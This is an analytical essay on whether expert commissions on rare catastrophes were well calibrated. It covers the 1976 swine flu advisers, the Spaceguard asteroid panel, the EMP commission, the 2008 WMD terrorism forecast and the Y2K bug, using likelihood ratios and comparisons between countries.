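# How well expert commissions on low-probability catastrophes have been calibrated

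## What the commissions claimed and how such claims can be tested

An expert commission is a temporary or standing panel of experts that a government or international body appoints to assess a danger and advise on it. Governments have convened many such panels on rare, very large disasters. A panel on road accidents can base most of its answer on last year's figures, but a panel on asteroid strikes has no such figures and must rely on judgement. That judgement can be assessed by its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events that a well-calibrated panel gives a 10% chance, about one in ten happens.

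Between 1976 and 2019, panels of this kind reported on five such dangers. The earliest panel considered influenza. In January 1976 a new swine strain infected army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and in March the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a standing committee under David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), met to consider a vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed that meeting from interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). When another new strain spread in 2009, President Obama consulted his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which gave him its *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza* (2009) that August. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, several more panels considered pandemics, including the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and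 the World Bank convened.

At Congress's request, NASA brought astronomers together to plan a search for near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's orbit. Their Spaceguard report came out in 1992. On 2 April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to create the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, to address the bug that could make computers storing years as two digits read 2000 as 1900. Its members were senators, so it was only loosely a commission, but it held hearings and gathered evidence much as a commission would. The committee published its main findings in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999).

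Congress also created a commission on high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (EMP), the burst of electric and magnetic fields from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere. It sat for three separate periods between 2001 and 2017. The law that revived it let the Secretary of Defense fill vacancies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2008). Four congressional leaders, two from each party, chose the nine members of the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Proliferation and Terrorism. The Office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi's *Congressional Leadership Announces Appointments to Commission* (2008) lists them. The WMD commission had 180 days. Its members and staff interviewed more than 250 officials and outside experts, and it published *World at Risk* (2008).

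| Panel | Who appointed it | Probability | Severity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza advisers, 1976 | Federal health officials; the CDC's director took the chair | No number; "strong possibility" in the chairman's memorandum | Comparison with 1918 (450,000 US deaths) | The 1976–77 flu season |
| Spaceguard asteroid panel, 1992 | NASA, at the request of Congress | Yes, as an average rate of impacts | Yes, a global catastrophe | None |
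| Senate Year 2000 committee, 1998–2000 | The Senate, from its own members | None | Loose: some disruptions, perhaps significant | 1 January 2000 |
| Panel on electromagnetic pulse, 2001–2017 | Created by Congress | None for an attack; a borrowed figure for a solar storm | Yes: "catastrophic" (2004), death of "a large fraction" of Americans (2017) | A 15-year horizon, for adversaries' capabilities only |
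| Panel on weapons of mass destruction, 2008 | Four leaders of Congress | "More likely than not", on a condition | No death toll in the forecast | End of 2013 |
| Influenza advisers, 2009 | The President | None for the scenario | Scenario of 30,000–90,000 US deaths | Autumn and winter 2009 |
| Pandemic panels, 2015–2019 | The World Health Organization and the World Bank, among others | Seldom | Yes, tens of millions of deaths at the worst | None |

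Only the 2008 commission gave both a deadline for a disaster and a probability that could be converted into a number. The table has many more entries for severity.

### Probability, severity and scenario

A probability claim states how likely an event is within a given period, while a severity claim states how much harm the event would do if it happened. Either can be right while the other is wrong. For example, a nuclear burst over Kansas might well black out half the country even if nobody ever attempts one. A decade without the event is therefore weak evidence against a high probability claim and no evidence against a severity claim. People who mock a commission because its disaster never came are often mistaken, since the commission may never have said how likely the disaster was.

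The EMP panel is the clearest case. Congress asked it about threats over the next 15 years, and its members answered with a capability-based assessment, which describes what an adversary could do without estimating whether it will. In an appendix on method to the EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2004), the members explain that they looked for capabilities that prudent officials could not exclude, and "did not attempt to establish the relative likelihood" of such a strike compared with other forms of attack. They quoted the economist Thomas Schelling on the tendency of planners to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. That is a fair warning, but they also concluded that the risk of attack, together with its consequences, had reached "a level that is not acceptable", and nobody can reach that verdict without assuming at least a minimum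 likelihood. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2008 that some analysts discounted the chance of a large attack in the near term. The commission's method gives no way to decide whether those analysts or the commission were right.

The EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017) does give a probability, an estimate credited to NASA of a 10 to 12 percent chance per decade of a solar storm like the one of 1859. That estimate has no bearing on whether North Korea will launch a missile. The report also calls such a storm "very likely" within "a matter of decades", which the estimate does not support. At 12 percent a decade, the chance is 32 percent over thirty years and 47 percent over fifty, and it takes about 180 years to reach 90 percent. According to a footnote, the estimate drops to 3 percent a decade under a different statistical distribution.

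Planning scenarios cause a different confusion because they describe outcomes that planners should be ready for and are not forecasts. PCAST's advisers described a "plausible scenario" for the autumn of 2009 in which 60 to 120 million Americans fell ill and 30,000 to 90,000 died, and they stressed that this was "a planning scenario, not a prediction". They chose that range of deaths from a wider one, since their working group estimated that perhaps 0.05 to 0.2 percent of symptomatic patients would die, and multiplying the extremes of the illness and fatality ranges gives 30,000 to 240,000 deaths. The British "reasonable worst case" for the same virus, which was not a forecast either, had three times as many deaths per head as PCAST's scenario, according to a passage quoted in the Deccan Herald's *H1N1 could kill 90000 in US says report*.

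Most people read the scenario as a forecast. The White House post announcing the study, *Diligence on H1N1* (2009), said the advisers had "laid out predictions" as best they could. Two days later, CIDRAP News's *CDC offers perspective on White House flu severity scenario* (2009) reported that the illness and death figures seemed to be drawing most of the public's attention, ahead of the recommendations. It would be unfair to score the 90,000 as a failed forecast, but a few pages later PCAST's working group did make a forecast that can be checked against a count of deaths. It said deaths from the new strain were "likely to be substantially higher" than deaths from seasonal flu, which the council put at 30,000 to 40,000 a year.

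The panels rarely gave probabilities. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Sencer Decides*, most members of the 1976 panel privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but no one debated the figure in the meeting. Sencer's memorandum to the President called a pandemic "a strong possibility", a phrase that would hardly have suggested a chance as low as 2 percent.

According to the chapter *Reflections*, Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of having refused to put a number on the probability of a pandemic, and many of their scientific colleagues thought it unprofessional to give a figure without laboratory evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the refusal was a mistake. A judgement stated as a number can be compared with others, and when two experts give different numbers they have to ask each other why.

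One committee member, Reuel Stallones, explained why he had felt no need for odds. He reasoned that public health would suffer avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and people had not been vaccinated, so the decision would be the same whether the chance of a pandemic was 20 percent, 2 percent or one in a million. This argument holds only if a false alarm has no downside, but the 1976 vaccine caused about one case of a paralysing nerve disorder for every 100,000 vaccinations.

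### Why one event cannot show calibration

If a panel gives a disaster a 10 percent chance and the disaster happens, the panel may have set the figure too low, or the figure may have been right and the unlikely outcome occurred. We can't tell which from the event alone. Calibration is a property of many claims, and even ten provide little evidence. If a panel's "10 percent" events really happen 10 percent of the time, the probability that at most one of ten occurs is 0.74, and if they really happen 20 percent of the time, it is still 0.38. With a hundred claims, the expected counts are 10 and 20, give or take 3 or 4, so the difference starts to show. No commission on rare disasters has made a hundred dated claims, and most made none.

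A single history can favour one estimate over another, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of the observed record under one estimate divided by its probability under the other. Suppose two panels assess the same disaster, and one puts the yearly risk at 1 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected annual deaths (the yearly chance multiplied by the deaths) are 10,000 on the higher estimate and 1,000 on the lower, so a programme that is worth its cost on the higher estimate may not be on the lower.

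Suppose 25 years pass with no disaster. The chance of this is 0.78 (0.99 to the 25th power) if the risk is 1 percent a year, and 0.98 if it is 0.1 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.78, or about 1.25, so someone who began evenly split between the two panels' estimates should end up only 56 to 44 in favour of the lower one.

A likelihood ratio of 20 would move an even split between two estimates to about 95 percent in favour of one. If one estimate puts the annual risk at 1 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, each year without a disaster multiplies the ratio in favour of the lower estimate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so reaching 20 takes some 330 such years. Testing the 1 percent estimate against the claim that the disaster is impossible shortens the wait only slightly. The ratio after 25 quiet years is still under 1.3, and if the 1 percent estimate is right, the chance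 of seeing no disaster stays above one in twenty for almost 300 years.

A disaster is far stronger evidence than its absence. The chance of at least one disaster in 25 years is 22 percent on the higher estimate and 2.5 percent on the lower, so an occurrence favours the higher estimate about ninefold. A panel that gave the higher estimate therefore has little to lose from a quiet period and much to gain from a disaster, both in evidence for its estimate and in reputation.

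Pooling estimates across disasters provides more evidence. If ten unrelated disasters had each received the same pair of estimates, 25 years without any of them would provide as much evidence as 250 years without one particular disaster, and the ratio would be between 9 and 10. But pooling tests only whether panels in general overestimate or underestimate risk, and it requires panels that state probabilities.

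### The prevention objection

When a predicted catastrophe does not happen, a commission's defenders can also argue that people heeded the warning and prevented it. This is the prevention objection, and it means that a quiet outcome does not show the warning was wrong. Some commissioners raised it in advance. Ten months before the date change, the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote, "We have made a difference." The WMD commissioners built the objection into their forecast, which applied only "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". If no attack followed, either the world had acted, the forecast was too high, or everyone was lucky. The forecast does not specify how much action would have been enough.

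The objection that precautions prevented the disaster is often true, as when a flood barrier keeps a city dry. But if it is accepted without evidence, no warning can be shown to be wrong, because both a disaster and its absence count in the warning's favor. Sometimes the evidence is against it. The 1976 swine flu strain had not been seen anywhere since the Fort Dix outbreak when Americans began to be vaccinated that autumn, so the vaccinations cannot explain its absence. In 2017, members of the EMP Commission complained that federal agencies and grid regulators had carried out none of their recommendations for protecting the electricity grid, so they cannot credit those recommendations with the absence of an attack. Deterrence, which was in place before the commission existed, may deserve some credit. The objection is strongest for the year-2000 bug, because governments and companies spent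 enormous sums on preparations before the date arrived.

### The tests that remain

Since waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens settles so little, the commissions' claims must be tested against other evidence. The plainest comes from resolvable claims, which have a date and a definition precise enough for anyone to say later whether they came true. One such claim can show that a panel was wrong, but not that it is often wrong.

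Comparing countries and businesses that prepared unequally can test the objection that preparation prevented the predicted harm. If it did, those that skipped it should have suffered. The Senate committee identified good candidates for this comparison. It cited estimates by the consultancy Gartner Group that Venezuela and Saudi Arabia were 12 to 18 months behind the United States in their Y2K repairs, and a survey in which more than 40 percent of 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing about the bug.

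Influenza and other pandemics do occur, so epidemiologists can compare a severity claim with the number of dead, though that number is itself an estimate. PCAST's working group conceded in 2009 that the number of mild cases was essentially unknown, and without it nobody knows what share of the infected die. Claims about asteroids can be tested better because astronomers can count the objects themselves. They can find them, work out their orbits and compare the number of large ones with what the 1992 panel expected, without waiting a million years for an impact.

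Engineers can test some claims about the severity of an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) by exposing equipment to a simulated pulse in a laboratory, and they can test experts' predictions at the same time. In a Pentagon programme that ran from 1992 to 1995, specialists sealed their predictions of which systems would fail before the tests began, and their pass-or-fail forecasts did no better than chance. The gravest EMP claims depend on a further step, from burnt-out transformers to mass starvation, that no laboratory can reproduce.

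Records of who sat on a panel, who paid for it and what its members did afterwards can show where to expect bias and whether panels with different members reached different answers about the same danger, but they can't show that a claim was false. In forecasting experiments, the same people answer many questions with set dates, which gives researchers the long series of scored claims that commissions never produced. Most of those questions resolve within months or a few years, so researchers have to assume that the results also hold for events that happen once a century or less.

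## A probability with a deadline: the forecast of a terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction by 2013

On 2 December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism warned the President and Congress that, unless the world acted decisively, terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Panels on rare disasters almost never give a probability, here above 50 percent, with a deadline. Because the forecast has an end date, its defenders can't say that the attack is still coming, and because it covers the whole world, nobody has to argue about where the attack should have happened.

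The wording is much less precise about the attack itself. The commissioners set no minimum level of harm and did not define "weapon of mass destruction." Congress had asked them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They decided early on to write only about biological and nuclear weapons, which could kill the most people, but kept the broad term in the forecast.

Jim Talent, the former senator who was the commission's vice-chairman, explained the choice of 2013 at a January 2009 hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Preventing Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010). He said the members believed the threat was near-term and wanted to emphasise this because Washington constantly put off important matters to deal with urgent ones. That is a decent reason to set a deadline, but it has little to do with estimating a probability.

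### Where the number came from

Despite their interviews, the commissioners published no calculation, no range of opinions and no count of who thought what. Within days, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in a post that the commissioners "simply make no attempt to explain how they got there". In a report card of January 2010, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) listed four factors behind the forecast: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, they had the reach and organisation to use them, and the materials and know-how were spreading. These are all reasons to worry, but they don't explain why the probability should be over 50 percent rather than 20 or 5.

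The 2008 report also contains a good argument for a lower figure. The commission accepted the view of officials and outside experts that no terrorist group could then carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, though one might learn quickly if it recruited skilled scientists. It cited Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, which released anthrax over Tokyo and hurt nobody because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. This evidence makes it hard to justify a better-than-even chance of a catastrophe within five years.

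Commissioner Henry Sokolski, who ran a non-proliferation think tank, said in an interview in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the forecast depended on a government estimate. Under that estimate, he said, the attack could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", an "extremely unlikely" nuclear attack, or nothing at all. That interview is the only source for his objection. In *Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski*, he signed the report but complained that the commission had given too little attention to the spread of nuclear weapons to new states and that the administration had refused it some classified studies. He did not mention the probability there.

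Other evidence fits his account. The chairman, former senator Bob Graham, told the House Armed Services Committee that the forecast was also the assessment of the US intelligence community. On the date of the commission's letter to the President, the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, told a Harvard audience that there was "better than an even chance" of such an attack within five years, and he included chemical weapons (*Remarks and Q&A by the Director of National Intelligence*, 2008). The commission's leaders later cited McConnell's endorsement to support their forecast. If Sokolski was right, McConnell was repeating the same estimate, so his endorsement was not independent support.

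A probability near one half is reasonable for a small attack. The commissioners described three biological attacks by non-state groups or individuals: a cult in Oregon that put salmonella in salad bars in 1984 and sickened 751 people, Aum's failed anthrax release, and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. At a rate of three attacks in about 24 years, the chance of at least one in any five-year period is 46 percent. The calculation is rough, since the count begins with an attack and leaves out minor poisonings, but it shows how someone could arrive at "about even" by counting small attacks. The same history includes no attack that killed thousands.

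The commission's aim of unanimity probably helped to keep the wording loose, since its nine members could all sign "more likely than not" while picturing quite different attacks. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor and a member of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, testified that its leaders had decided at the outset to seek a unanimous report, that this had been "challenging in the extreme", and that most members had some background in the subject but were not experts.

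### What 85 experts said in 2005

Three years earlier, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) had come closest to supporting such a judgement with numbers. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists whose opinions he respected and got 85 replies. He warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but his questions were more precise than the commission's forecast because most of them specified the harm.

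| Attack, anywhere in the world | Within 5 years: median (average) | Within 10 years: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack involving a nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Terrorist "dirty bomb" (explosives that scatter radioactive material) affecting a major portion of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

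Lugar put the combined risk of any of the four as high as 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. He did not explain how he reached these figures, and *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reported that no combination of the medians or averages produced them. However, if the four risks are treated as independent, the medians combine to 48 percent over five years and 67 percent over ten, which round to Lugar's figures. His report had ruled out that method because the risks are not independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, the true combined figure is lower.

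Much of the five-year figure comes from the dirty bomb, so it supports the commission's "more likely than not" less than it seems to. The commission wrote about nuclear and biological attacks, the kinds that kill many people. The estimates of Lugar's experts for those two combine to 19 percent using the medians and 33 percent using the averages, both well below an even chance.

Journalists missed these distinctions from the start. An appendix to Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collects documents that cite the survey, including a news item whose headline gave a 70 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist act. The experts' average for a nuclear attack was 29 percent, which included attacks by governments.

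Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks in the survey had happened by 2024. The chlorine trucks that insurgents blew up in Iraq in 2007 are a possible counterexample, but the explosions, not the gas, caused most of the deaths. Four respondents had put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100 percent, and they were wrong. A decade without an attack cannot disprove any estimate below 100 percent.

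The survey's most telling answers were about how many countries would get nuclear weapons, because those questions had clear outcomes. The median guess was four new nuclear states within ten years and six within twenty. The actual number was one, North Korea, which first tested a device in 2006. Of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question, 69 guessed too high, as did 60 of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question.

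Michael Krepon, one of the 85 experts, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to hold up. That is too harsh on his colleagues, because an expert who gives an attack a 10 percent chance over five years expects no attack nine times out of ten. Krepon's explanation for the pessimism is better. He quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who observed that the people interested in the question are the ones inclined to worry about it.

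### Did it happen?

No terrorist set off a nuclear weapon between 2009 and 2013, and the public record shows no death from a biological attack in those years. The events that could plausibly count as the predicted attack all date from 2013, the last year of the forecast.

| Event in 2013 | Weapon | Attacker | Deaths | What a reader must accept to count it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan al-Assal, Syria, March | Sarin, a nerve agent, or something like it | Disputed; government and rebels blamed each other | About 25 | Chemical weapons count, and the rebels did it |
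| Boston Marathon, April | Pressure-cooker bombs | Two brothers | 3 | Ordinary bombs count, as they do in US criminal law |
| Letters to President Obama, a senator and a judge, April | Ricin, a poison from castor beans | A Mississippi man | 0 | Poison in an envelope counts even if it harms nobody |
| Letters to Obama and Mayor Michael Bloomberg of New York, May | Ricin | A Texas woman | 0 | The same |
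| Ghouta, near Damascus, August | Sarin | The Syrian government, according to the US, Britain and France | Several hundred to more than 1,400 | Chemical weapons count, and so does a government's attack in a civil war |

The ricin letters fit the forecast's wording best, because the commissioners listed ricin among their examples of biological weapons and the letters went to political figures. But they killed no one, so they did less harm than even the letter in Sokolski's account, which might kill "one or several people". Prosecutors said that each sender was trying to frame somebody else, so it is doubtful that the letters were terrorism. The Ghouta attack did the kind of harm people feared, but a state carried it out, with a weapon the commission had chosen not to write about. McConnell was answering a question about terrorism, but his sentence, taken literally, covers Ghouta. He spoke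 of an attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons "in some place on the globe" and named no attacker.

The commissioners' public statements are the best guide to what they meant by their forecast, but those statements were inconsistent. According to the Arms Control Association, Graham pointed out in December 2008 that the anthrax letters had killed five people but had also cost billions of dollars, which suggests that he thought a small attack could count. Six weeks later he told the House Armed Services Committee that terrorists had never used a weapon of mass destruction anywhere. That statement leaves out both the anthrax letters and Aum's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

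At the same hearing, Allison restated the forecast as a "successful" nuclear or biological attack. By 2010 the commission's leaders were expecting an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". Nothing in the table comes near that, so the forecast did not come true in the sense its own members mostly gave it. The ricin letters arguably fit its literal wording, but a forecast of attacks that small would not have been alarming enough to lead the news.

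### What five quiet years are worth as evidence

One failed forecast at slightly better than even odds is weak evidence against whoever made it. Suppose a rival panel had put the probability of an attack at 5 percent, a plausible figure given that 39 percent of Lugar's respondents put a nuclear attack within five years at 5 percent or less. The rival's probability of no attack would have been 0.95, and the commission's, on the most cautious reading of its forecast, 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.5, or 1.9 to 1 in the rival's favour. A reader who began evenly split between the two panels should end up about 66 to 34 for the rival.

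Even a panel that had called the attack impossible would have gained only a 2 to 1 advantage over the commission. If the commissioners privately meant 70 percent, the ratio rises to 3.2, but they did not state that figure. Lugar's ten-year figure was 70 percent, and ten years without any of the four attacks it covered counts against it by the same 3.2 to 1.

If the ricin letters count as an attack, the result reverses and favors the commission by 10 to 1 (0.5 against 0.05). But a rival forecaster who knew that such letters counted would not have said 5 percent. Two panels' forecasts can be compared only if both panels define the event the same way.

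Several forecasts from the same person are better evidence of calibration than one. According to the Cato Institute post, Allison warned in 1995 of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade unless governments took determined action. In 2004 he judged a nuclear attack on America "more likely than not" in the decade ahead, and in 2006 he repeated this without shortening the period. No such attack occurred. The later periods overlap with the commission's, so the ratios cannot simply be multiplied, but the misses all suggest that he overestimated the risk.

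### Whether the world acted

The commission's defenders can still point to the word "unless" in the forecast and argue that preventive action averted the attack. Unusually, there is a document that can be used to test that argument.

Congress had extended the commission for a year, and its chairman and vice-chairman graded the government's progress in a January 2010 report card. The 17 grades were four As, four Bs, four Cs, one D, three Fs and one incomplete. The Fs were for the ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack, congressional oversight and the recruitment of security experts. They wrote that nearly a quarter of the five years had passed and that the risk "has continued to grow" in that time, so by their own account the condition for safety had not been met.

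The forecast could still be defended on the grounds that the grades covered only the United States, not the "world community", and that nearly four years remained. American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, and governments held summits on securing nuclear material in 2010 and 2012. But the commission had called a biological attack the more likely kind, and its leaders saw the worst failure in that area. This defense would therefore need some evidence that biological security improved sharply after January 2010. The two men may have graded harshly because they wanted Congress to pass laws, but then the danger was smaller than they said, which also counts against the forecast.

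The commission also allowed for luck in its report card. Terrorist groups might become less hostile, or an attack might fail in execution, as an attempt to blow up a flight to Detroit had a month earlier. But it said planners should assume that what was likely to occur "WILL occur", which turns a probability into a planning scenario. Luck does not help defend the forecast, because a probability of just over one half already implies an almost equal chance of no attack.

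## The year-2000 computer bug: comparing countries that prepared with countries that did not

The year-2000 bug is easier to study than the WMD commission's warning because every country faced the same fault on the same night, and some had spent years on repairs while others had barely started. The commission warned the whole world, so nobody can check what would have happened if governments had ignored it.

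### The fault

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits because memory was expensive, and few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gave the example of a period running from July 1998 to July 2005. A program that subtracts 98 from 05 gets minus 93 years instead of 7, or 93 if it drops the minus sign. A $1,000 deposit at 5 percent compound interest should grow to $1,407 in 7 years, but a program that calculated interest for 93 years would credit the customer with about $93,500.

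In January 2000 the bug led a video shop in New York State to bill a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years, at $2.50 a day. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists this bill and dozens of other failures. Martyn Thomas is a software engineer who led Deloitte's international Y2K work and later audited the preparations of Britain's air traffic service.

Programs that processed future dates failed well before 2000. Thomas repeats a story that Marks and Spencer, a British retailer, turned away tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

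Programmers could store every year with four digits, which was thorough but expensive, or make programs treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which was quicker but only postponed the problem. Users who needed a quick fix could set the clock back. Embedded processors, the small chips inside lifts, pumps and power stations, caused more alarm because their owners often couldn't repair them and nobody knew which ones used dates.

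### The forecasts

The earliest forecasts were of cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*, the estimates given at a congressional hearing in April 1996 were $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide. The federal government spent $8.34 billion, so the federal estimate was more than three times the actual cost.

In July 1997 Ed Yardeni, a Wall Street economist, put the chance of a severe world recession in 2000 at 30 percent. He raised it to 40 percent that November and to 60 percent in March 1998, for a recession in which US output would fall by at least 4 percent. In *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998), he admitted that there was "nothing scientific about my assessment" and that he used a number to convey his conviction and concern.

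The recession Yardeni had warned of did not come in 2000. Compared with a forecaster who had given it a 5 percent chance, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.4, or about 2.4 to 1 against Yardeni, which is only weak evidence against him. His reasoning was weaker than this score suggests. He had no progress reports from companies, so he relied mostly on the slow repairs at federal agencies and assumed that other organisations were doing about as badly. But the agencies sped up. The share of their most important systems that were ready for 2000 rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent in December 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors.

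In July 1998, Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, gave a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours, and a 15 percent chance of lesser but still significant disruption. He gave a 60 percent chance that business failures abroad would cause trouble in Britain, and a 20 percent chance of no measurable economic damage. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) described these odds as fairly typical of what engineers working on the problem thought at the time. In the event, there was no measurable economic damage. His forecast was wrong, but not badly, and most of the error came from the 60 percent he gave to trouble from abroad.

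The Senate committee said in February 1999 that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January because "the data simply does not exist." It still made less definite forecasts for each industry. It thought a prolonged nationwide blackout was unlikely but called local and regional outages "a distinct possibility", and it expected the worst effects abroad. The first two forecasts held up, although short local power cuts, which happen almost every winter, would have been enough to confirm the second. The committee also warned that the federal government would not repair all its critical systems in time, which was correct, but only 0.1 percent of them were left unrepaired.

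In September 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published its second report, *The 100 Day Report*, which analyzed other countries' readiness at length. The committee was too pessimistic about those countries, as it later acknowledged. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

The more optimistic forecasters did better. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, reported that from September 1999 it had predicted few if any serious disruptions and no nuclear safety incidents. The centre worked with the official Y2K coordinators of more than 170 countries, and it concluded that they had almost always predicted better than outsiders. The Senate committee had compared this kind of self-reporting to letting students grade their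 own tests. The coordinators turned out to be right, but since nothing serious happened anywhere, any reassuring forecast would have come true, whether or not the forecaster was well informed.

John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, told the House of Representatives on 4 November 1999 that electricity, telephones, finance and the main transport systems would "make a successful transition", though not every system would be fixed (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reports that President Clinton, after reading the council's last report before 2000, expected "no major national breakdowns". Both were right, but by then engineers had tested most of these systems. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* recounts that Australia's Treasury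 could not see why anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks, and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers.

The least accurate technical forecast was about embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 percent of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, after more testing, the predicted rate was 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. With about 7 billion such systems in the world, the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to about 70,000. The Senate committee reported the lower rate only after the rollover to 2000.

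### What broke, and what the repairs cost

The final Senate report counted hundreds of computer problems, none of which caused serious disruption. Several of the largest were in the United States. A ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites failed and did not fully recover until 3 January. Warning systems for wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can bring down an aircraft, stopped at eight sites for about two hours. GAO said this could have affected flights in severe weather. Contractors for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

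The count is certainly too low. The Senate committee noted that companies and governments gained nothing by reporting failures, and 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the cooperation centre although reliable news services had found some there. The count also includes events that may have had other causes, since the committee could not check each one. These include a few of the worst entries, such as a failure at a Ukrainian nuclear plant that cut power generation by 45 percent. Thomas counts 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the committee's entries for Spanish and American nuclear plants mention only faults in non-critical or non-safety systems. Still, a very large failure, such as a bank collapse or a week-long power cut in a city, would have been hard to hide.

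Estimates of the cost vary by a factor of two or more. The Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) at $134 billion, and Gartner at $150 billion to $225 billion. For the whole world, IDC estimated $320 billion and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated $500 billion.

### Countries as a natural experiment

The table lists what outsiders thought of six countries whose preparations were in doubt and what then went wrong there, with the United States for comparison. The Senate committee, GAO and Thomas reported the failures.

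| Country | Preparation, as outsiders saw it | Failures recorded after the date change |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Its national Y2K body first met in February 1999 | Court computers failed in Naples and Venice; a court system in Bari erased its 1999 data; faults in telephone billing |
| Russia | The Senate committee worried about nuclear plants and missiles | A boiler pump failure left 8,900 people without heat; telephone switches failed in two places |
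| South Korea | Some large companies were doing nothing, according to Anderson | About 900 families lost heating; a court summoned 170 people to appear in 1900 |
| Japan | Some assessors rated it a high risk | Faults in nuclear plants' monitoring systems; record-keeping errors at about 12 small brokerages |
| China | Analysts doubted its readiness | Some cash machines would not pay out; credit-card and e-mail faults at the central bank |
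| Venezuela | 12 to 18 months behind the United States, according to Gartner | A laboratory analyser shut down; so did a temperature monitor at an aluminium works |
| United States | Spent $100 billion or more | An intelligence satellite system failed; misdated Medicare claims; wind-shear alerts stopped at eight sites |

Nobody reading only the right-hand column could pick out the country that had spent $100 billion.

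John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, had argued in the Australian press before 2000 that the scare was overblown. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that countries that had done little to prepare suffered no more than countries that had done a lot. He concluded that most of the money, including an estimated A$12 billion spent in Australia, was wasted. Except for a few critical systems, he argued, organisations should have followed a "fix on failure" policy, repairing faults only once they appeared, as they do with ordinary software bugs.

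He also argued from timing. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, because many programs look ahead and many organisations began their 2000 financial year early. That implies about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he concluded that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero. This goes a little too far, because the owners of most critical systems had been repairing them for years by 1999, so the lack of reported failures reflects the repairs as well as the size of the problem. The argument works better for poorly prepared organisations, which also passed these dates without serious trouble.

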